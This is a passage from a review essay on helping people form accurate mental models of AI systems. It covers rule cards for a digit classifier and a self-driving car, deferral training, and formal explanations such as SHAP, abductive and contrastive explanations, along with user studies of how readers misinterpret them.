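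Someone who followed the card on 100 open and 100 closed zeros from the same pool would judge 138 of them correctly, or 69%. The card's rate for closed zeros looks low for a classifier that was right on 89.2% of its test digits. For the experiments, Linja selected digits so that half of the labels were wrong, and the card's counts may come from a similar pool. If so, a user who took the rates at face value would expect far too many errors in ordinary use.

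The reason on a card is only a suggestion, and a wrong reason could give the reader a new misconception even if the rule predicts well.

After reading the card, the learner sees new digits and predicts the classifier's label for each. If the prediction is right, the feedback confirms it and repeats how the rule applies. If it is wrong, the feedback explains which rule the learner should have used and why.

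### Four experiments with handwritten digits

Linja tested this training on students at Michigan Technological University, who took part for course credit (58 in Study 1, 51 in Study 2, 45 in Study 3 and 46 in Study 4). Each student worked through four pairs of digits that the classifier confuses (0 and 6, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, 4 and 9), with a different kind of training for each pair. After training on each pair, they predicted 32 of the classifier's labels. Half of these labels were wrong, so always answering with the digit a person would read would score 50%.

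| Training | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples of correct labels | 51% | – | – | – |
| Examples of errors | 56% | – | – | – |
| Both, in separate blocks | 55% | – | – | – |
| Both, mixed together | 56% | 69% | 81% | – |
| Rule card only | – | – | – | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | – | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | – | 73% | 92% | 91% |

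In Study 1, students saw 40 examples for each pair and then did little better than guessing. They did worst after seeing only correct labels. The task was harder than in the later studies because it included both sixes labelled "0" and zeros labelled "6", and because Linja had chosen the digits without regard to any pattern.

For Study 2, Linja kept only one direction of error for each pair and replaced digits that fitted no pattern. The new instructions also stressed that students should predict the classifier's label instead of judging the digit themselves. Students with no training scored 65%, higher than any trained group in Study 1. Differences between the studies therefore reflect the test items and instructions as well as the training, so the fairest comparisons are within each study. In Study 2, mixed examples added four percentage points to the untrained score. Practice with feedback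 added eight, and the card made no further difference.

Study 3 removed digits that appeared in both the training and the test, and digits to which more than one rule could apply. The advantage over no training doubled to eight points for examples and rose to 19 for the card with practice. In Study 4, the card alone added 11 points, practice alone added 14, and the two together added 17. The three-point difference between practice alone and the combination was not statistically significant.

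### What the rule adds to the cases

In Study 3, students probably scored 11 points higher with the card and practice because they were told the rule. The choice of pictures can't explain the difference, since the cards used the same pictures as the examples-only training. Even practice without the card included the rule in the feedback after every answer.

Naming the pattern seems to help most when people also have to apply it, but practice itself may account for part of the gain. None of the studies tested practice with only right-or-wrong feedback, so we can't tell how well students would have worked out the pattern that way. The baseball study described earlier suggests they might have struggled, since its participants learned the classifier's answer after every prediction and still did no better than someone who always predicted the correct label. In Study 4, the card without practice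 beat no training by slightly more than bare examples had in Study 3, but the comparison is rough because the students were different.

These results weaken the case for leaving people to generalise from examples alone. They don't show that a rule can replace examples, because every kind of rule training included them. The pictures on the card show how large a gap counts as "open", the practice items are also cases, and nobody tested the sentence without pictures. The card helps in much the same way as the remark that there is a single cut-off in the example of the numbers from 1 to 10. Learners find out from the card which kind of rule to consider, then work out the detail from the cases.

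The high scores in Studies 3 and 4 also depended on each test item fitting exactly one of the rules. Users of a real classifier will meet digits that fit none of the rules or several at once. In Study 2, where the items fitted the rules less neatly, the rule training beat examples by only four points. All the participants were students, and they took each test immediately after the training.

Another reason to be cautious about what the experiments show about misconceptions is that Linja told participants the classifier was wrong half the time. This already contradicted the belief that it reads digits as people do, so the students mainly had to learn where the errors were. A user who has never suspected any errors might pay less attention to the card.

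### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

Linja's fifth study applied the method to Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which drives the car while a human supervises. The rules came from an earlier analysis of 273 events that drivers had described on social media in the first six weeks of a wide test release in October 2021. Unexpected use of lanes was the most common complaint. According to one card, the car often drives down the middle of a residential road without painted lanes, possibly because it treats the edges of the road as the edges of its lane.

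Nobody could count how often this happened without a car and many suitable roads. Linja replaced the rates with a green, yellow or red light that combined how common a problem was with how dangerous it was. The lights are easy to understand, but a yellow light could mean either a common nuisance or a rare danger, which call for different kinds of attention.

The 47 participants were licensed drivers who had never driven an autonomous vehicle. Each studied two of four rules and answered eight practice questions about video clips. They then watched 12 new clips, three for each rule. Each clip froze at a critical moment, and the participants wrote down what they thought the car would do next. They scored 30% higher on the rules they had studied than on the others.

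This study had no examples-only training, so it doesn't show that rules are better than cases for teaching people about a car. Linja also hoped that the rules would help people understand the system as a whole. The design could not test this because it compared scores on the rules a participant had studied with scores on the two they hadn't, and any general improvement would have raised scores on all four rules.

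Average trust in the system fell from 3.07 before the training to 2.87 after it and 2.70 after the test. Linja suggests trust might recover as people see more of the system's successes. But a person supervising a car that sometimes drives towards oncoming traffic should perhaps trust it less. The test itself may also have caused part of the fall, since some participants said they were surprised by questions on rules they hadn't studied. Of the 13 participants interviewed, five said they were now less likely to buy such a car, four said they were more likely, and four said nothing had changed.

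The drivers whose posts supplied the rules were in effect writing explanations for each other. In *Collaborative Explainable AI*, Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) describe a system designed for this purpose, similar to a question-and-answer site such as StackExchange. They argue that users often develop their own explanations of an AI system, which are lost if nobody shares them. Such a site can collect reports of failures that a developer has little reason to advertise. However, it is a poor way to estimate how often failures happen, because people are more likely to post about a car that swerved than about one that stayed in its lane.

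### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

Predicting an output is not quite the same as knowing whether to accept it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach the second skill with selected cases. In their model of the learner, a person who meets a new case z recalls the teaching examples that seem similar enough:

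B(z) = { i : K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ }

The teacher can choose the teaching examples zᵢ. K measures how similar the new case is to zᵢ, and the learner sets γᵢ, which determines how similar it has to be for the lesson from that example to apply. If B(z) contains any examples, the learner follows the majority of their lessons, weighted by similarity. Otherwise, the learner relies on old habits.

The researchers used a four-step lesson to influence that decision. The learner answers a question, then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next, the learner sees two examples, one just inside the region where the lesson applies and one just outside it, with a list of words typical of the region. Finally, the learner writes a rule for when to rely on the AI.

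They tested this on questions about Wikipedia passages, using a simulated AI that was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. Three groups of 50 people took a test of 15 questions, and for each question they could answer themselves or let the AI answer. Two groups had nine lessons before the test and couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding. The third group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer first.

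People who had the full lessons scored 58.2 on a measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones, compared with 57.6 for those who had no lessons. The similar scores are hard to interpret because the untaught group had extra information during the test. The full lessons seemed to help people recognise questions they should answer themselves, on which they scored 67.6, compared with 57.6 for the untaught group. The lessons didn't seem to help them recognise questions they should leave to the AI, on which they scored 50.7, compared with 57.8 for the untaught group.

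The rules that people wrote help explain this. The right lesson was always that the AI was good or bad at a certain topic. Only 25 of the 50 people who had the full lessons worked this out. Another 14 wrote about the type of question or chose a group that was too broad or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those who found the right lessons scored 62.8, and the others scored 53.5. More careful participants may have done better at both tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that learning the lessons raised their scores. In the group that saw highlighted words but no description of the region, only 14 people found the right lessons.

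Half of the learners had therefore seen well-chosen cases, contrasts and feedback without finding a pattern that can be stated in one short sentence. The researchers had considered written guidelines, but noted that experts would have to develop them for each task. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of such guidelines in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people should change how much they rely on the AI. A large language model then describes each group, repeatedly revising the description by contrasting cases inside and outside the group, and people learn the resulting rules before they start work. In user studies of object detection and question answering, they found that this training can make people more accurate when working with an AI. People no longer have to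 guess which cases a lesson covers, but they depend on the language model having described the group correctly.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that such descriptions should be *actionable*, *simple* and *significant*. An actionable description helps people decide whether to rely on the AI and what to do if it is wrong. A simple one is easy to remember, and a significant one covers a behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. The sentence about the unclosed zero does well on the first two, since a user who sees an open zero labelled "6" knows to change the label to "0". Its significance depends on how often people leave their zeros open and on what the digits are for, since an error in a postcode may delay a letter but the same error in a drug dose could kill someone.

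### Letting people make a robot fail

People can also learn about failures by causing them. *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems* (Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues, 2023) combined this with short explanations of how the technology works. In one exercise, participants moved a camera, a light and objects until the software stopped detecting a wet-floor sign. The instructions led them through five causes of failure, such as poor light and an odd camera angle.

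In another exercise, a small robot moved around a tabletop model of a hospital while a screen showed the distances its laser measured. The experimenter placed the robot in two corridors that produced the same pattern of distances, so participants could see why the measurements might not identify which corridor it was in. They also saw the laser miss a glass door and the thin legs of a table. These cases counter the belief that a robot sees a room as a person does, because the screen shows how little information the robot has.

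In the test, participants predicted which scenes would cause a failure, chose the reason and then chose a way to fix it. The training improved their answers about navigation, but they already did well on object detection beforehand, so there was little left to teach. Participants who did the exercises in person learned more than those who used a website with videos. However, the in-person group also had an experimenter beside them, while the others had one only on a video call, so causing the failures themselves may not explain the whole difference.

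*Towards Improving User Expectations of Robots* (Balali, Afflerbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion survey that shows why a good score on familiar failures may not be enough. The researchers asked 68 people about phone apps they already used, such as filters that add a virtual mask to a face. Average scores for the four apps ranged from 0.83 to 0.88 out of 1 on the same kind of test. Yet many participants rejected the statement that the apps don't "know" whether a face is there and only look for anything face-like. They also tended to think a filter could recognise a particular person, although it only has to find a face.

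These people had learned about bad light and awkward angles from everyday use, but they still misunderstood what the app does. Their mistaken belief would matter only in other cases, such as when someone expected a filter to work on their own face but not on a stranger's. The participants also often failed to see that a robot might use the same technology as their phone, so they did not readily apply what they had learned from one set of cases to another.

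### Telling users about a model's limits

A quicker approach is to tell users how reliable the AI is without training them to recognise its failures. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, most with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict which of the AI's answers would be wrong. The tree sorted these individuals into groups, and one set of participants saw the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals" beside each suggestion.

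| Information shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |
| Suggestion and AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The gain was small, given that accepting every suggestion would have scored 80%. The researchers had also arranged for the confidence and accuracy figures to be misleadingly high for half of the AI's errors. Participants who saw either figure were more likely to accept those errors, and less likely to accept errors where the figure was low. They followed the figures sensibly, but had no independent way to notice when the figures were wrong.

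The participants never saw which characteristics had put someone in an unreliable group. The researchers did not show the full tree because it could overwhelm people, but the accuracy figure alone gave participants no pattern to learn and apply elsewhere. It is therefore unsurprising that the participant groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how well they understood the AI.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested examples and a warning about limits, with its main hypotheses registered in advance. The 418 UK participants judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, while other groups saw two confident assessments, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's assessment.

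Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference to how well people's trust matched the AI's performance. Compared with giving no examples, the warning had some effect on ratings of individual assessments, but the effect depended on which performance measure the researchers used. It had no reliable effect on responses to a general trust questionnaire. The warning was also hard to act on because it did not identify which of the 15 assessments to doubt, whereas a rule about open zeros at least identifies the zeros that need checking.

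Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between participants' trust in the assessments and the AI's measured performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But the AI's performance differed between the sets, so the gap would vary even if everyone gave the same ratings. The difference was much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

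People's trust did not become more accurate as they worked through the 15 lesions. They had little opportunity to learn, because nobody told them which assessments were right. Someone who can't diagnose melanoma may not be able to tell a confident error from a confident correct assessment.

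## Formal explanations: what they guarantee and how people read them

Rule cards and warnings use words such as "often" and "could", and readers have to judge how broadly those words apply. A formal explanation has a defined meaning, so someone can check whether it is true of the model. This precision helps users only if they understand what the definition leaves out.

A small model makes it easier to compare the main types. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a high income and either savings or a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the borrower can't. The lender approves an applicant with a high income and savings but no guarantor, and somebody wants to know why.

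### Feature attribution

SHAP, the best-known tool for feature attribution, scores features with Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Imagine learning the applicant's details one at a time. At first, the chance of approval is the average for all applicants, and each new detail may raise or lower it. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when we learn that feature, taken over every order in which we could learn the details. For a set N of n features, the value for feature i is

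φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. S stands for the features we already know, and v(S) is the model's average output over inputs that match the applicant on those features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

We count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and assume that half of all applicants have a high income, half have savings and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. The lender then approves 3/8 of applicants. If we learn about the income first, the chance of approval rises from 3/8 to 3/4. If we learn about it last, the chance rises from 1/2 to 1. Averaging these changes over all six orders gives 5/12 for the income, 7/24 for the savings and −1/12 for the lack of a guarantor.

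These scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output, here 5/8. They do not guarantee that changing a high-scoring feature would change the decision. They also depend on the population. If nearly everyone had a guarantor, the scores would be different even under the same lender's rule. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva note in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) that exact calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets of features, which passes a million at 20 features, so SHAP usually estimates the scores.

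A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, displayed as a heat map. A simple version measures, for each pixel, how much the score for a label would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This takes little computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives the result for every pixel. But the result holds only for tiny changes. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the score only up to a certain brightness, and the pixel is already well past it. The map will show nothing there, although blanking the pixel would lower the score. For the open zero, the map doesn't guarantee how closing the gap would affect the score, because drawing a line across it is a large change.

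### Rule lists and surrogate trees

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that apply in order. The lender could use this one:

1. If the income is not high, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there is a guarantor, approve.
3. Otherwise, if there are savings, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

If the list is the model, anyone who follows it will get the model's output for every applicant, but the model has to be simple enough to write down. Even then, the list can be a poor explanation of a single decision. Our applicant passes through the first three rules, so a record of the steps would be "high income, no guarantor, savings". The missing guarantor made no difference, since the lender would also have approved the applicant with a guarantor. A list that checked savings before guarantors would make all the same decisions, and this applicant's record would leave out the guarantor.

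*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) explains the results of finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One automaton in the paper accepts "bbbbb", and the third letter is enough to explain why, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in third place. Following the automaton's steps could wrongly suggest that the first two letters explain the result, because it reaches an accepting state after reading them. The paper also proves that some automata need an exponentially growing number of states, while the explanation of any single result never needs more than a fixed number of letters. A transparent model can therefore be much harder to read than an explanation of what it did.

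Most models are not rule lists. A *surrogate* is a simple model, often a decision tree, that a developer trains to imitate the outputs of a complicated one. Its *fidelity* is the share of test inputs on which the two agree. High fidelity does little to guarantee that a surrogate shows where the complicated model makes errors. For example, the mistaken belief that the digit classifier reads as people do would have high fidelity, because it correctly predicts the classifier's output on most inputs.

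According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), developers can exploit this weakness by training a surrogate for both fidelity and apparent fairness, which makes the model look fairer than it is. An auditor can look for this by comparing the surrogate's fidelity across groups of people, but any imperfect surrogate will show some differences.

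### AXps and CXps

Logic-based explanations cover every possible input instead of an average. Let κ(x) be the model's output for input x, and let v be the input that needs explaining. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a set X of features for which

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

and which has no smaller subset with the same property. Fixing the features in X guarantees the output, whatever the other features are.

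A minimal change set (CXp) is a set Y of features for which

there is an x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

and which again has no smaller subset with the same property. Changing the features in Y can change the output while everything else stays the same. The formal literature calls this a contrastive explanation, but the basic definition accepts any different output, whereas the everyday question "why P rather than Q?" names a particular foil.

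To find an AXp for the lender's decision, a program can start with all three features and try releasing them one at a time. When it releases the guarantor, the lender still approves everyone with a high income and savings, so the program drops the guarantor. If it also releases the savings, the lender might refuse, so it keeps the savings, and it keeps the income for the same reason. The only AXp is therefore {income, savings}. The CXps are {income} and {savings}, because the lender would refuse an applicant who lost either one. {guarantor} is not a CXp, because gaining a guarantor would not change the decision.

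The AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps and vice versa, so each family determines the other. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every set in a family, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets. In the example, a set must contain both features to hit {income} and {savings}, which gives the AXp. Either feature alone hits {income, savings}, which gives the two CXps. This relationship holds for every classifier, because fixing a set of features guarantees the output only if every combination of features that could change the output includes at least one of the fixed features.

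### How a formal method produces a counter-example

Every CXp comes with a *witness*, an input that shows the change. For {savings}, the witness is an applicant with a high income but no savings or guarantor, whom the lender refuses. This applicant is a counterfactual for the original applicant and a counter-example to the claim that a high income is enough.

A program can test any belief of this kind by searching for an input that has the supposedly sufficient features but a different output. Finding one gives it a counter-example to show the user, and finding none proves the belief. The program can also use the hitting sets to guide this search. For example, {income} contains nothing from the CXp {savings}, so the witness for that CXp refutes the belief. Formal methods can therefore supply the cases for a non-formal explanation, though someone still has to find out what the user believes.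 With images, the search also needs limits, because a witness made of random dots would be little use to a person reading handwriting.

A witness shown alone has the same ambiguity as Wittgenstein's green sample, because the user can't tell whether the lender refused over the missing savings, the missing guarantor or something about the income. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) resolves this by finding an AXp for the witness that includes the features that changed. For the refused applicant, this AXp is {savings, guarantor}, since the lender refuses everyone who lacks both. The full explanation is that without savings, and still without a guarantor, the applicant would have failed whatever their income, so the user gets both a contrary case and a proof of how far it generalises.

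### Where Shapley scores mislead

Létoffé and colleagues use AXps to judge Shapley scores. They call the scores misleading if a feature that appears in no AXp gets a nonzero score, or if a feature that appears in at least one gets zero. The lender's scores fail this test because the missing guarantor appears in no AXp but scores −1/12. A defender of SHAP could reply that applicants without a guarantor do have a lower chance of approval on average, which is all the score means.

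One of Létoffé and colleagues' own examples is harder to defend. A model has two features, A and B, each either 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is −0.5 when B is 0 and 1.5 when B is 1. For the input where both features are 1, fixing A guarantees the output, and the output can't change unless A changes.

With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning A first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Learning B first raises it to 1.25, and learning A then lowers it to 1. The changes due to A are +0.25 and −0.25, so A scores 0, while B scores 0.25. A user who treats the scores as a measure of importance will conclude that only B matters. The researchers built this model to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. However, they found the same pattern in models with smoothly varying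 outputs.

Their remedy keeps the Shapley formula and changes v. In the new version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, A then scores 1 and B scores 0. The lender's scores change as follows:

| Feature | Score from average outputs | Score from guarantees | In an AXp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 5/12 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Savings | 7/24 | 1/2 | Yes |
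| No guarantor | −1/12 | 0 | No |

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's ranking of features with the ranking from nuSHAP, a tool that uses the new version. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. Their conclusion that there was "essentially no correlation" fits the MNIST digits, where the average overlap was about 0, but not a dataset of iris flowers, where it was 0.84. The disagreement shows that the choice of v can change the ranking a great deal, but not which ranking would help a person predict the model. For complex models, nuSHAP also checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs.

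### The argument from guarantees

The best argument for formal explanations is that a case proves nothing about other cases, and somebody has to choose which cases to show. Hinns and colleagues imagine Bob, who uses a model to decide on loans, and Alice, whom the model rejects. Bob tells Alice that she would have got the loan if she had earned 10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change as few features as possible, but he gave the longer one to hide the role of gender.

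Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that doesn't rank first by the criterion the provider is supposed to follow. Outsiders can rarely detect it. Bob could look at all the possible explanations, pick the one he likes, and then claim to have used another respectable criterion that favours it, such as the smallest overall change. In experiments, Hinns and colleagues found that valid counterfactuals often varied so much in quality that the effect of cherry-picking couldn't be distinguished from the ordinary differences between them. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure might not notice it.

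Bob couldn't have used a correct AXp to hide the role of gender. Changing gender alone would reverse the decision, so {gender} is a CXp. Every AXp must contain at least one feature from every CXp, so every AXp for Alice's rejection includes gender.

This protection is incomplete. If gender mattered only in combination with income, Bob might find an AXp that included income and left gender out. A decision can also have several AXps. For an applicant with a high income, savings and a guarantor, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} both guarantee approval, and the lender could choose which to show. Only a complete list of AXps or CXps prevents this selection. SHAP scores offer less protection. Hinns and colleagues describe research in which models discriminated on real data while their SHAP scores looked harmless, because SHAP tests a model on artificial inputs that a dishonest developer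 can make the model treat differently. The argument from guarantees therefore supports AXps and CXps much better than it supports attributions or surrogates.

Marques-Silva (2026) argues in *Trustable Explainable AI* that high-stakes uses of AI require this kind of rigour. According to the talk, programs can find an AXp quickly for decision trees and several other kinds of model, but there have been "no observable improvements" with plain AXps for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019. Researchers have turned to weaker versions, which hold only for inputs close to the original or only within a sample. The guarantee also depends on the software being correct, and Marques-Silva cites work that found bugs in publicly available explainers.

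Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets, made by ensembles of decision trees and by neural networks with 273 to 1,121 parameters. Counterfactuals took an average of 2.1 seconds to compute for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. This is fast, but the networks are tiny compared with any modern image classifier.

The explanations were also long. The median number of features that had to change was one, but including the features that had to stay fixed, the median was 8 for the trees and 19 for the networks. For about a fifth of the network predictions, every feature had to stay fixed or change in a specified way, so the guarantee covered only the witness. Ignatiev and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the explanations. A user might remember the single change, forget the 18 conditions attached to it, and so believe something that wasn't proved.

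### What people read into an explanation

Readers often infer more from a correct explanation than it contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this with 200 people in the UK and models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). They chose models simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction varied with two features, a counterfactual, and the model itself.

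For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how important each measurement was, but not whether a higher BMI would raise or lower the predicted risk.

When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of people got it right with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it didn't, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% realised they couldn't infer the answer. Random guessing would have given 33%. The two explanations that people understood best, the map and the bar chart, were among those they most often over-interpreted. People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were also more confident than those who recognised that the answer was missing.

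The explanation may not have caused all of these errors. Most people would expect a higher BMI to raise the risk of diabetes whatever a chart shows, so they may have answered from general knowledge. The statements also differed between kinds of explanation, and some may have been harder than others. But a user who fills a gap in an explanation with general knowledge is projecting human reasoning onto the model, and a correct bar chart did little to stop this.

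### Correcting a misread explanation

If an explanation lacks something, adding another might help. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first tried this in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The model was a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Interviewees saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and curves that showed how the score would change as each feature varied.

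The researchers asked which features had mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped, what would happen if the feature increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions, but the interviewees rarely noticed this. All nine treated the size or shape of a curve as a sign of the feature's importance. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four used SHAP scores to work out how a feature should change, and one of them reasoned that features with negative scores "were low and we need to increase them". But a negative score means only that the current value counted against the applicant, and that value might be too high rather than too low.

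Next, the interviewees saw all three explanations together. Between them, these contained every answer, but seeing them didn't reliably correct the errors. People tended to keep using the explanation they liked best and to treat agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. Even after reading the SHAP scores, one person still thought the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Neither the display nor the chatbot made clear why the first explanation couldn't support the conclusion.

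The researchers then built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator, which works like a refutation text. If a user asks something that the current explanation can't answer, the chatbot points this out, gives the reason, and supplies an explanation that contains the answer.

An online study tested the Explanation Navigator with 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group also used a chatbot that described the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Explanation Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then, without a chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people gave it.

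| Support before the test | SHAP scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that described the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that described the limits and added a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Describing the limits corrected some of the misreadings, and adding a second explanation corrected more. All the differences within each column were statistically significant. With SHAP scores, accuracy on the four questions that the explanation did answer also rose, from 67.6% to 79.2% with the first chatbot and 80.4% with the second. It would have fallen if the chatbots had only taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often.

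The online study had no group that received a second explanation without a description of the limits, so the evidence that a second explanation alone isn't enough comes from nine interviews. Even with the full system, people over-interpreted the explanation on more than a third of the relevant questions shortly after using it. The test also measured how well people understood the explanation, not how well they could predict the network's scores. Xuan and colleagues removed a misconception about SHAP scores or curves, but it is unknown whether this also improved people's mental models of the network.

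People did not always respond well to being told about an explanation's limits. Among people who saw SHAP scores, those who used the first chatbot rated the scores as less detailed than those who had no chatbot, although the scores were equally detailed. The full system removed this effect, perhaps because it also answered the user's question instead of only rejecting their inference.

### Leaving out or grouping irrelevant detail

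Readers can also struggle with an explanation that contains too much detail. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) studied two ways to simplify the steps a logic program takes to reach a conclusion. In one illustration, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or mud. *Removal* deletes details that don't distinguish the cases, such as spiky leaves when every flower in the collection has them. *Clustering* merges details that have the same effect, so "grows in water" becomes "grows in water or mud".

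Just under 100 people learned about invented rules for flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each rule, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations, which is a test of forward simulation. Each of four groups saw a different version of the explanations: in full, with details removed, with details clustered, or with both changes.

People who saw clustered details, with or without removal, classified the new cases more accurately than people who saw the full explanations. Removal alone made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw both changes were significantly faster than those who saw the full explanations or clustering alone. Saribatur and colleagues credit removal for the gain in speed, but they report no significant gain for the group with removal alone. That group had 15 people, compared with 44 in the group with both changes,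 so the study could easily have missed an effect. The overall difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049), and people's confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

The benefit of clustering makes sense given how the participants had to learn. Someone who reads "grows in water" in an explanation of one flower doesn't know whether mud would do as well, and two examples may not settle it. If they read "water or mud", they know that it would. Removal doesn't help with new cases in this way, and it makes the explanation true of fewer of them. An explanation that omits the spiky leaves is correct if every flower in the collection has them, but a reader who applies it to a smooth-leaved flower may predict a scent where the full rule would not.

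## Experiments comparing examples with formal explanations

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid compared four versions of one formal explanation, so their study can't show whether people would have learned more from examples. In a direct comparison, some people get examples and others get a formal explanation of the same system, and then everyone does the same task.

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 107 experiments, found that explanations improved people's performance in some experiments but did not improve it or made it worse in others, for example because people had too much information to take in. Only a minority of the experiments measured performance. An earlier review of 97 papers, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), grouped user studies by what they measured. That grouping also helps when comparing examples with formal explanations,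 since predicting what a system will do and knowing when to rely on it are different skills.

### Predicting the system's output

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020) compared rules with examples in *Evaluating XAI*. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and used a program that advised them on insulin. For each situation, described by three factors such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep, the program advised a higher or lower dose than usual. One group saw a rule giving the limit at which the advice would change, for example a temperature of 26 °C. Another group saw two past situations, one on each side of the limit and both as similar as possible to the current one, with the advice that had proved correct in each. A control group saw only the advice.

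After 18 of these situations, everyone predicted the program's advice in 30 new ones and picked the factor that had decided it. People who had seen rules were better at picking the decisive factor than the other two groups (p < 0.001), and people who had seen examples were no better than the control group. The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (p = 0.264).

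Knowing the decisive factor may have helped little because there were only two possible answers and even the control group had seen the advice in all 18 practice situations. Someone who had noticed that exercise usually went with a lower dose could often predict the advice without knowing the exact limit. Each group also had only about 15 people, and van der Waa and colleagues warn that the experiment may have lacked the statistical power to detect a real difference.

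For image classifiers, the usual alternative to examples is a heat map. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether heat maps add anything to examples. The 64 participants predicted whether a neural network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. With each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar training images: six in which the network had found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw heat maps of these examples.

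People who saw heat maps as well as examples predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who saw only the examples (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph in 14. Guessing would have given 50%, so people did not do much better than chance even with a dozen relevant examples, half of them errors. The heat maps made people notice the highlighted features, but Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether this drew attention away from other properties. A heat map can highlight an ear or a tail, for instance, but not the brightness of the whole picture. Because all participants saw examples, the experiment doesn't show how much the examples themselves contributed.

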